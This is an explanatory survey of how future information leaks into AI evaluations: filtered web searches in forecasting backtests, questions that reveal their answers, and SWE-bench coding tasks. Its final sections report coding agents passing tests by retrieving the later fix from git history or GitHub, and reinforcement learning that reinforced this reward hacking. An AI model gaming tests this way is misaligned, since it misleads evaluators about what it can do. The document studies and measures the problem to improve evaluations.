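Search results can reflect later events even if every page in them is old and unchanged, because today's search engine chooses which pages to show. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, the second result was an article on how the Electoral College works. January 6 had no strong association with American politics until a crowd stormed the Capitol on that day in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

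Search results limited to pages before a given date can still hint at later events. A search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 returned, among its top five results, a discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer known mainly to users of a Barcelona fan forum. An agent forecasting in 2022 which young players would become stars would get a strong hint from that result, even if every word in the discussion dated from 2022.

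Paleka and colleagues also compared searches for two dates, with results limited to before 2022. "October 7" returned prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East, which fits the date's later association with the Hamas attack of 2023. "June 18" returned mostly neutral pages about the date and nothing on the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that date in 1815. So the search engine does not seem to favour battles for every date.

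These are a handful of examples, and Paleka and colleagues present ranking leakage as a strong hypothesis. Confirming it would require the results Google gave for the same searches at the time. If they are right, saving old copies of pages isn't enough to keep future information out when a present-day search engine chooses among them. They suggest ranking pages with an older language model or with TF-IDF, a formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's rarer words. Either method might find pages that are much less useful, which would make the agent look worse than it is.

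### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

El Lahib and colleagues measured how often later information gets past the filters. Their audit covered 393 resolved Metaculus questions on Google and 389 of the same questions on DuckDuckGo. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 different pages from each search engine. They then gave gpt-oss-120b the question, its correct answer, the as-of date and the text of each page, and had it score the page's leakage from 0 to 4.

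| Score | Later information on the page | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or irrelevant | "Copyright 2024" |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | The answer | The official registry shows that X ratified and that Y is not eligible to |

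The judge could give at most a 3 for a telling absence. About a third of all pages contained some information from after the as-of date (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo). Most questions had at least one page with a serious leak:

| Questions with at least one page scoring | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | 71.0% | 81.2% |
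| 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These percentages are based on all the pages available to an agent, but few agents read 100 pages. For the 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 where Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer, an average of 2.6 pages did so. An agent that opened ten of 100 results at random would find at least one of these pages about 23% of the time (1 − 0.974¹⁰ = 0.23). The real risk is probably higher because agents open the pages that look most relevant.

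Two people checked the judge by scoring 134 pages and settling their disagreements. The judge gave the same score as they did for 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same. Most of its errors were by one step, and its weighted kappa was 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers had also tested drafts of the judge's instructions on these pages, so agreement on new pages may be somewhat lower.

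Because the judge scored so many pages per question, even rare false alarms could affect the results. If it wrongly gave a 4 to one clean page in 500, it would flag about 18% of the questions for which no page revealed the answer. The audit had no control group of pages saved before the as-of date, which would have shown how often such errors occur. The judge may also have missed some leaks, because it read only selected passages of long pages. The figures of 41% and 55% could therefore be too high or too low, although the cases above show that leaks did occur.

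Leakage was more common for older questions:

| Year of the as-of date | Google pages with later information | DuckDuckGo pages with later information |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

(The set had no questions from 2024.) This pattern is consistent with pages picking up later information as they age. Recent as-of dates may therefore be better, but even for 2025, more than a quarter of the pages contained information from after the question opened.

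### How much the leaks improve a forecast

In the forecasting experiment described earlier, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different selections of the Google pages for the 93 questions from 2025.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information (score 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
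| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Giving the model more than 70 clean pages barely changed its mean score, while about five strongly leaking pages cut it by more than half. The medians are low because the model was nearly certain of the right answer on most questions when it had leaking pages, and a few bad misses account for much of the remaining error. The model did slightly worse with only the pages that scored 4 than when it also had those that scored 3. The researchers think the extra pages helped the model interpret a single misleading snippet correctly, but with only 93 questions, the difference could also be chance.

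The gap probably overstates how much leakage inflates an ordinary backtest, for three reasons. Every question had a page that revealed the answer. The researchers supplied the leaking pages alone, whereas an agent would find them among dozens of others. They also used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, as judge and forecaster, so a page it rated as decisive was likely to sway its forecast too, even if another model would interpret the page differently.

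### Repeating searches after the outcome

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoid the first two of these problems. In September 2026 they recorded what commercial search services returned for open questions on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They later took 60 of the questions that had settled, 44 of them about sport and culture, without selecting for leakage. For each question they repeated two of the original queries, once without a date filter and once with the service's own filter set to the as-of date, which was the time of the last recording.

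A language model with access to the outcomes marked every result containing information from after the as-of date. It counted a question as revealed if those results all but stated the outcome. Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast each question from the filtered results, with any leaking pages left in, and also from the results Tavily had returned live.

| Search results | Leaking results, no filter | Leaking results, with filter | Questions revealed, no filter | Questions revealed, with filter | Brier score, with filter |
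|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serper | 32% | 17% | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily | 42% | 18% | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 31% | 27% | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |

Gemini scored 0.224 with the search results recorded live, which needed no date filter. The judge marked 3% of these results as leaking and 10% of the questions as revealed, even though the outcomes were still unknown when Tavily returned the results. Most of these cases were false alarms, such as an article about an earlier game, or information that was already public, such as a review score that had already passed the question's threshold. These rates serve as a control, which the audit of Google and DuckDuckGo lacked. The filtered searches had far higher rates.

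Each filter failed in a different way. Exa's filter removed every result that Exa had dated after the as-of date, but 61% of its results had no date, and the filter let those through. With Serper, which supplies Google's results, 12% of the results were dated after the as-of date. Tavily attaches no dates to its results, so Tao and colleagues could not tell how its filter chose them. A fourth service, Parallel, can only exclude pages from before a chosen day, so its filter is no use for a backtest.

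The leaks were large enough to reverse the conclusion about whether Gemini forecast better than the market. On live evidence, Gemini was less accurate than the market, whose prices scored 0.176 across all the settled questions. With Exa's filter, Gemini scored 0.080, so an evaluator who trusted the filter would have concluded that Gemini was far better than the market. The improvement was also statistically significant with Tavily's filter, but not with Serper's.

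Tao and colleagues repeated the searches within about two months of the as-of dates, so using recent questions doesn't prevent leakage either. The type of question probably matters as much as its age. Many sites report the result of a football match within hours, and some replace their preview of the match with the final score at the same address. There were only 60 questions, most about sport and culture, so the exact percentages may differ for questions on politics or economics.

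A forecasting system that used different search services had much less leakage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimates that about 1.65% of its search results contained later information, despite instructions to the services to exclude later articles. The system's baseline Brier score was 0.1159. Removing every response that a language-model judge had flagged raised the score only to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. The judge caught only 16 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample of 502 search records. But on 64 questions that were still open when the system made its forecasts, where no leak was possible, it scored 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the market.

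Part of the difference may arise because *AIA Forecaster* checked search snippets and the passages that the system cited, while El Lahib and colleagues checked text from anywhere on the page. The questions also differed. *AIA Forecaster* took its questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Many of these ask, for example, whether a share price or the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a certain day, and few web pages outside databases state the answer. Evaluators therefore have to measure the leakage rate for their own search service and questions instead of relying on a rate from another study.

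### Why checking dates or instructing the model does not repair this

One possible fix is to check the date printed on each page after the search and discard pages that are too recent or undated. The NATO page and the 2016 article with the recent box beside it would both pass this check. The check also can't detect ranking leakage, because the pages involved are old.

Discarding undated pages has a drawback too, because it removes many legitimate documents. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues recorded had a publication date, and 6.7% of those were dated after the day the team retrieved them. Many of those later dates came from match previews that used the date of the upcoming event, which Google advises website owners not to do. Accepting only documents dated no later than retrieval would have discarded about two thirds of the collection, even though all of it was public when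 the team retrieved it.

Removing a page because it leaks future information can also bias the test. Paleka and colleagues note that an article may have suggested the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version and perhaps made a worse forecast. If the evaluator deletes the article, the agent avoids that mistake and looks better than it would in real use.

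Leaving the pages in and telling the model to ignore anything it learns from after the as-of date may not stop it from using that information. In their standard instructions, Tao and colleagues already told models not to use knowledge of later events, "including the outcome", and Gemini still scored 0.080 with Exa's filtered results. El Lahib and colleagues told their forecaster that the conditions for settling the question had not yet been met, but it used the leaked answers anyway.

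Telling models to forget memorised facts also fails. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) confirmed this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. In one example, a model told to reason as if it were January 2023 was still influenced by Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. With web pages, the model also often can't tell which facts came after the cutoff date, because the page has no date or a wrong one.

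A date filter is still useful for a first selection, because without it most results may be too recent to use. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses the date filter of the Brave search engine as the first of four safeguards. In an audit, a language model classified 341 of 2,272 results from its searches (15%) as leaks. The system therefore has another model remove later information from the results before they reach the forecaster. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) does the same.

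## Forecasting questions that give away their own answers

A backtest can leak future information before the agent opens any pages, because the evaluator usually picks the questions after learning how events turned out. Both the choice of a question and its wording can hint at the answer. A question from a public forecasting site also comes with other people's forecasts, which an agent can copy. Researchers began to examine these problems closely after 2024, when several groups reported that language models forecast about as well as people, or better.

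### The claims of 2024

In February 2024, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues described a system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* that searched news services, summarised the most relevant articles and combined several forecasts into one. They tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, all opened in June 2023 or later. The system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the platforms' crowd forecasts (lower is better). According to the abstract, the system "nears the crowd aggregate" and beats it in some settings. It did so most clearly when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the question was fairly new, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. On those forecasts, 22% of the total, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247, so it beat the crowd only where neither did much better than always forecasting 50%, which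 scores 0.25.

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024) called this the best of four such papers but objected to how it presented the result. Halawi and colleagues had themselves described a difference of 0.02 as a large margin, and their system trailed the crowd by 0.03. (FutureSearch disclosed that simple systems with superhuman accuracy would make much of its own work obsolete.)

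In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, written for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The bot prompted GPT-4o to search for articles, weigh the reasons on each side and give a probability. On 177 past questions from Metaculus, its accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the crowd. Accuracy usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, so a forecast of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

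Criticism came within days in the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a version of the announcement posted on the forum LessWrong. One reader searched Google for an Israeli attack on Iran, the subject of a test question, limiting results to before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The reader later confirmed that the bot's code also looked for tags showing when a page was last updated, but doubted that the tags were reliable.

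Danny Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions opened after November 2023. It scored 0.195, much worse than the crowd's 0.141. Halawi also found that GPT-4o knew who had become speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of October 2023. A question in the Metaculus data was about this, and Phan and colleagues had assumed that the model's knowledge stopped in October. FutureSearch added that the bot beat the crowd only after some post-processing of its forecasts, and asked whether it would still win if the crowd's forecasts were processed the same way.

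Phan and colleagues defend the word "superhuman" in the announcement. They argue that crowds outperform most individual forecasters and that the bot matched the crowd. They compare the bot to image classifiers, which people call superhuman on a standard test even though doctored images can fool them. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the bot having matched the crowd, which the critics disputed.

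Live tests soon gave better evidence. Metaculus ran quarterly tournaments on questions that were still open, and *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results. A team of the best bots scored below a team of professional forecasters in all four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025, and the gap was statistically significant in three of them. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) were still modestly ahead of the best model on ForecastBench.

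By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single round in 2024. Even if the institute is right, the earlier claim of superhuman forecasting came nearly two years too soon.

### What the fact of being asked reveals

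Suppose an evaluator in 2025 collects old questions that have resolved, meaning that their answers are settled, and includes one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows the date of the test can deduce that the answer is no, even without knowing that she died. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died before then.

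They call this logical leakage. The leaked answer can also be yes. Halawi and colleagues tested on questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and Paleka and colleagues give "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" as an example of a question that could be included under such a rule. It can resolve to yes on any day before 2036 but to no only in 2036, so if it has already resolved, the answer is yes.

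The size of the hint follows from Bayes' rule. Let q be the probability of yes on the as-of date. Let a be the probability that a question whose answer will be yes has resolved by the time the evaluator collects it, and b the same probability for a question whose answer will be no. Among the resolved questions:

P(yes | resolved) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The result is 0 for the Queen question, where a is 0, and 1 for the Sudan question, where b is 0. Less extreme cases also leak information about the answer. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of becoming law by December, and an evaluator collects resolved questions in June. By then, half of the bills that will pass have done so, but parliament has definitively rejected only a tenth of the others. The formula gives 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08), or 56%. A forecaster who says 20%, the best answer without hindsight, will on average score worse than one who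 says 56%.

A model may exploit this without reasoning about the test. If developers tune a system on past questions chosen the same way as the test questions, it can learn that questions with distant deadlines usually resolve yes. Halawi and colleagues trained their system only on questions that had resolved before June 2023, so it could have learned this pattern.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark, the share was at least 10%. If a forecaster would otherwise score 0.25 on the leaking questions but gets them all right, its average improves by about 0.01 when they make up 3.8% of the dataset and by 0.025 when they make up 10%. These gains are too small to account for a very good score, but they matter when the gap between the system and the crowd is 0.03. Paleka and colleagues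 say they have no proof that any forecaster's results would have been worse without the flaws.

Halawi and colleagues did notice and prevent a closely related leak. They simulated forecasts on up to five dates per question, and had to decide how to space them. One of their questions, opened on 17 April 2023, was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off by the end of the month. It did so on 20 April. Spacing the dates evenly up to the 20th would have revealed that something had settled the question early, which for a question of this kind means yes. They therefore calculated the dates from the official closing date:

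Date k = opening date + (days open − 1)^(k/5), for k = 1 to 5

A question scheduled to stay open for 70 days gets forecasts about 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after it opens. If it resolves on day 42, the last forecast is dropped and the other four keep their original dates.

Paleka and colleagues' rule for choosing questions is to keep one only if the evaluator could by now have confirmed the answer, whatever it turned out to be. The Starship question qualifies from May 2023, whether or not the rocket flew, and the question about the Queen qualifies once her hundredth birthday has passed. This means selecting questions by their deadlines and ignoring when they actually resolved.

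A benchmark can give away answers by accepting only questions that have already resolved. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues accepted questions from the prediction market Polymarket only if they had resolved by 16 September 2026. They quote "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?" as an example of a market question. It could qualify only if the answer was yes, because a no would not be known until the deadline passed. Deadlines in the benchmark run as late as the end of December. A late deadline gives away the answer when the event could happen on any day before it, but not when the result comes out on a scheduled day in August, because yes and no are both known by the cutoff.

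Following the rule leaves fewer usable questions, and especially few long-range ones. If a model's training ended six months ago, every deadline has to fall within those six months. Paleka and colleagues note that skill at such short-range forecasts may not carry over to longer ones.

### Questions written from later news

Forecasting sites produce too few questions for some purposes, especially training, so researchers also have language models write questions from news articles. For example, a model might read an article published in November and write a question that someone could supposedly have asked in October.

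One question in Daily Oracle, a benchmark made this way, is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and anyone who did should have expected the answer to be no. But a forecaster who knows where the questions come from will say yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of questions too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they admit the estimate is subjective.

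News reports favour things that happen. A newspaper reports that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. News coverage also has a form of the survivorship bias found in finance. A company that shuts down in the first quarter gets little coverage afterwards, so no article prompts a question about its third-quarter revenue, for which the correct answer would be zero.

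To measure how much the wording gives away, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer earlier questions without any documents, then tested it on later ones. The model could hardly have forecast anything, so they attribute any success to patterns in the wording. On Daily Oracle, they report accuracy above 80% on yes-or-no questions, compared with 50% for guessing, and up to 80% on four-option questions, compared with 25% for guessing. On human-written yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59%, respectively. Rebuilding the four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions lowered accuracy to 55%, still more than twice the rate of guessing.

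One remedy is to add slightly altered copies of each question with the opposite answer, so that "yes" is no longer the safe guess. Daily Oracle did this, but its questions remained too specific.

The answer can also appear in the question outright. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) describes OpenForesight, a training set of about 52,000 questions that ask for a name or place instead of yes or no. One model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 articles, and another discarded invalid ones and picked the best question from each article. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the exact text of the answer, although the instructions had forbidden it. The second model then rewrote those passages, which fixed about 90% of the cases, and a simple text search caught the rest.

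A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, with the leaks left in, became worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The same model improved when trained on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed, and improved more with only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter.

A text search can't detect a question that reveals later news without naming the answer. One sample question produced by the same method asks who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, and its background note mentions a scheduled parliamentary vote. As a precaution, Chandak and colleagues gave their models only articles from at least a month before the resolution date. A model with articles only up to mid-June may therefore learn from the question itself that Ukraine is about to change its prime minister.

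Articles also report some events late, so the answer may have been public before the question's supposed resolution date. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to look for the earliest date each answer was known, then checked the questions by hand. They considered this too expensive for the training set, and they list late reporting as a remaining limitation.

Evaluators can even select questions by how well the available evidence predicts the answer. Wang and colleagues criticise the benchmark Hindcast for keeping only the Polymarket questions on which Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. An agent that simply believes the consensus on Reddit will do very well on such a test, but less well on questions where that consensus is wrong.

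### Copying the crowd

An agent can also answer a question from a forecasting site by repeating other people's forecasts. For example, since May 2023 people on Manifold had been betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. An agent asked the same question in 2025 could find the market's probability and those explanations.

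Copying a market price from before t0 isn't lookahead leakage. The price was available at t0, and a user who wants the best available forecast would want the agent to consult it. A price from after t0 does leak information, since prices move towards the outcome as news arrives. But copying even an earlier price makes a comparison with people circular. An agent that repeats the crowd's forecast on every question gets exactly the crowd's score, and the evaluator may report that it has reached human level although it has made no forecasts of its own.

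Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting sites, and participants see the price each of these questions had ten days before forecasts are due. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a participant would get by submitting those prices unchanged. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always forecasting 50% scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
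|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the leading AI system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than a constant forecast of 50%. With it, they gained about 16 points but still did worse than they would have by copying it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Close agreement with the price does not prove copying, because a good forecaster may reach a similar number independently. The superforecasters also had the price, so comparing them with the AI systems is fairer than it first looks. But both scores are misleading if readers take them as measures of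 how well a forecaster could do without the price.

An evaluator can hide the crowd's forecasts. Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots in its tournaments, and Wang and colleagues block 14 prediction-market domains, although an ordinary news article may still quote the odds. For ambitious benchmarks, Paleka and colleagues suggest instead giving every forecaster the market price and measuring how much the forecaster improves on it. Halawi and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this measurement. Averaging their system's forecasts with the crowd's improved the Brier score from 0.149 for the crowd alone to 0.146, so the system evidently contributed a little that the crowd had missed.

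### Writing questions without hindsight

The most reliable fix is to leave as few decisions as possible to anyone who knows the outcome. Wang and colleagues start from calendars published before t0, which list upcoming company earnings, central bank decisions and official statistics. They include events because they were scheduled, regardless of the results. For earnings, they took 45 large American companies in a fixed order from lists that already existed.

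They also set each question's threshold by a fixed rule that uses the latest first estimate published before t0, so the threshold doesn't depend on the outcome. Without the rule, a writer who knows that British growth came in at 0.7% might ask whether it would exceed 0.6%, or might avoid a threshold so close to the result.

| Type of question | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Official statistics | Latest first-release value before t0 |
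| Central bank decisions | Interest rate in force at t0 |
| Company earnings | Midpoint of the company's own guidance, or last year's figure if there is none |
| Share prices and other markets | Closing price on 30 June |
| Weather | Same month of the previous year, or the official normal |
| Box office | Opening takings of the predecessor film |

For one-off events such as elections and drug approvals, a calendar or formula is not enough, so an AI agent searches earlier news for events that were still pending. A second agent, without web access, checks that each question has a clear answer, was still open at t0 and contains nothing published later. The release includes 254 of the 292 candidate questions. The agent that reviews the questions belongs to the same model family as the one that writes them, so it may overlook the same things.

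The release did not fully follow this design. Agents searched the open web when writing the questions on geopolitics, sport, culture and weather, and some of those on health. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could see the outcomes when they wrote some questions. Across the release, 62% of the answers are yes. In an earlier trial with an as-of date in March, the share was 63% for questions the agents wrote and 22% for questions taken from Polymarket.

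That gap could exist without hindsight, because markets often list many candidates of whom only one can win. Yes answers were also most common in technology (78%) and politics (73%), where writers had used only sources dated before t0, rather than in the fields where they had searched the open web. Still, a forecaster who knew only the overall share of yes answers could say 62% every time and score 0.236, instead of the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Publishing that constant forecast's score, along with the accuracy of a small model given only the questions' wording, would let readers judge how much of an agent's result the questions themselves could explain.

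## Software repair tasks that contain the later fix

Most tests of coding agents use bugs that developers have already fixed. The best known is SWE-bench, released in 2023 with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers share code. A user reports a bug in an "issue", a developer responds with a "pull request" (a proposed set of changes), and the project merges it.

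According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix was merged. The agent edits the code, and the evaluator runs tests that the developer's fix passes. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built the harder SWE-bench Pro from pairs of consecutive versions of a project. It kept a pair if new tests failed on the earlier version and passed on the later one.

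| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500, screened by software developers | Python |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Nine others, including Java, Go and Rust |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 731 | Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript |

The as-of date of such a task is the moment before the project merged the fix. The agent may use any code, discussion or documentation from before then, as the original developer could. The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent gets information that the realistic setting would not offer. The later fix is such information, because someone repairing real software can't see how another person will solve the same problem.

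### Why setting a repository back leaves the fix in it

Most projects keep their history in git, a program that stores a complete snapshot of the project at every commit (a saved version). Each commit records which one came before it, and git never overwrites an old one. Like Alder's table of earnings, a repository therefore holds every version and can return the one that was current on a given day.

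To build a task, the benchmark's maintainers typically copy the whole repository and use git to restore the files from the base commit, the last commit before the fix. Restoring the old files doesn't delete the later commits, so the copy given to the agent still contains the fix.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that removing the later commits takes several steps. People usually find commits through references, which are names such as branches (separate lines of development) and tags (often labels for releases). Git also keeps a log of where each reference used to point. Deleting a reference removes only the name, so the commit remains readable. When Git cleans up its storage, it deletes commits that no reference leads to, but by default it keeps recent ones and any still listed in the log. A maintainer therefore has to delete the later references and the log, force an immediate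 clean-up, and then check that nothing from after the base commit is left.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

In September 2025, Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents working on SWE-bench Verified were reading later commits that contained the fix. In one run, a model working on version 5.2.4 of the testing tool pytest found that later versions had fixed the bug, and decided to apply the same change.

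The maintainers replied that they had written code to hide later history, had believed it was sufficient and had now corrected it. They said the problem had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. A critic objected that the team had described its own search as quick and preliminary, and had no automatic way to check old runs. Nobody had measured how often the problem occurred, though the maintainers' estimate may well have been right for the agents of the time. One maintainer added that only recent models seemed to look for the fix, perhaps because of how developers had trained them.

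The correction did not cover every version of the benchmark. The code that *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) used to build test machines removed later history only from Python projects, so the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual still contained their fixes. The researchers removed the later commits and tested eight models before and after. No model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. A two-point change is only six tasks and could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why none of the eight models improved.

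By then SWE-bench Verified was losing its value for another reason. Scores rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025 and to 97% by September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* argued that improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, which is memory leakage. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

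SWE-bench Pro had the same fault as its predecessor, and users began reporting it on GitHub in 2025. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes public test machines that showed the right version of the files but still stored later commits, branches and tags. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which runs a public dashboard of model scores, found agents using both the stored history and GitHub itself. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS describes its repairs and warns that other copies of the benchmark may still have the fault.

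### Training that rewards looking up the fix

Developers also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many of them and training strengthens whatever behaviour passes the tests. If the repository contains the fix, training can strengthen the habit of looking for it.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026) describes an experiment that trained another company's model, Qwen3-32B, on test machines that still contained the later commits. The model tended to earn its rewards by looking at those commits. Xiaomi tracked this by counting telltale commands in the model's runs, which measures attempts to look but not how many succeeded. The company says it removed the later commits from the machines it used for MiMo-V2-Flash and repeatedly confirmed that the model did not behave this way.

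*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, gives percentages. The team trained a version of its Qwen-Turbo model in the ordinary way, and another with a monitor that read each run and reduced the reward for suspicious steps, such as searching for the original pull request. It then tested both on three SWE-bench variants. The averages were:

| Share of runs (%) | Ordinary training | Training with the monitor |
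|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flagged shortcut | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8 | 61.1 |

An evaluator who looked only at the total would have preferred the first model, although it solved far fewer tasks without a flagged shortcut. But the same monitor supplied both the training penalty and the measurements, so the table would miss any shortcuts a model had learned that the monitor could not recognise. The Qwen team tried to limit that risk by reviewing new runs after each stage of training and adding any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

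### Cursor's audit

Cursor, which sells a coding tool, published the most widely cited measurement in 2026. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI auditor that read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at the maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the agent passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web, and in 9% it found the fix in the repository's history.

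Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a sealed setup. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked network access except to approved package registries (services that programmers download software libraries from). Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study.

The fall in Opus's score after sealing is a better estimate of how much retrieval inflated it than the 63% of passes in which Opus retrieved the fix. If Opus could have passed none of those tasks without retrieving the fix, its sealed score would have been about 32% (0.37 × 87.1). It scored 73.0%, so it could pass roughly three quarters of them another way, by solving them or by remembering the fix from training.

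Scale AI's Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. Losing the other 114, out of 731 tasks in total, lowered its score by about 16 points, close to the 14-point drop Cursor found.

Retrieval also changed the models' ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual with the network open, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2%, ahead of GPT-5.5 (77.8%) and Opus 4.6 (76.3%). In the sealed setup, it scored 71.6%, behind Opus 4.6 (76.1%) and GPT-5.5 (74.4%).

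Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons because it sells Composer and promotes its own private benchmark, but the result it published here counts against its own model. Jain reports no human check of the auditor's verdicts, though the fall in scores does not depend on them. Some of Cursor's test machines predated SWE-bench's removal of later history, so agents on current machines might use stored commits less. The rate also depends on the prompt, since agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

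In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) directly tested the effect of the prompt. They removed later commits from the test machines and ran three models on SWE-bench Multilingual, with and without network access. In some runs they instructed the models to build the solution independently, without using upstream sources, later commits or remembered code. The same three models judged by majority vote whether each run contained a shortcut. The judges agreed with human readers on whether an agent had tried a shortcut in 87.8% of a sample.

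| Tasks solved / runs with an attempted shortcut (%) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, network on | 80.6 / 60.7 | 87.7 / 84.7 | 89.6 / 90.1 |
| Ordinary prompt, network off | 71.2 / 58.7 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 76.9 / 91.0 |
| Added instruction, network on | 73.4 / 14.2 | 75.3 / 9.8 | 76.9 / 13.8 |

Each model scored nearly the same with the network cut as with the instruction added, which suggests that these scores, 71% to 77%, are close to what the models can do without looking up the fix. Only the instruction reduced how often they tried to look it up.

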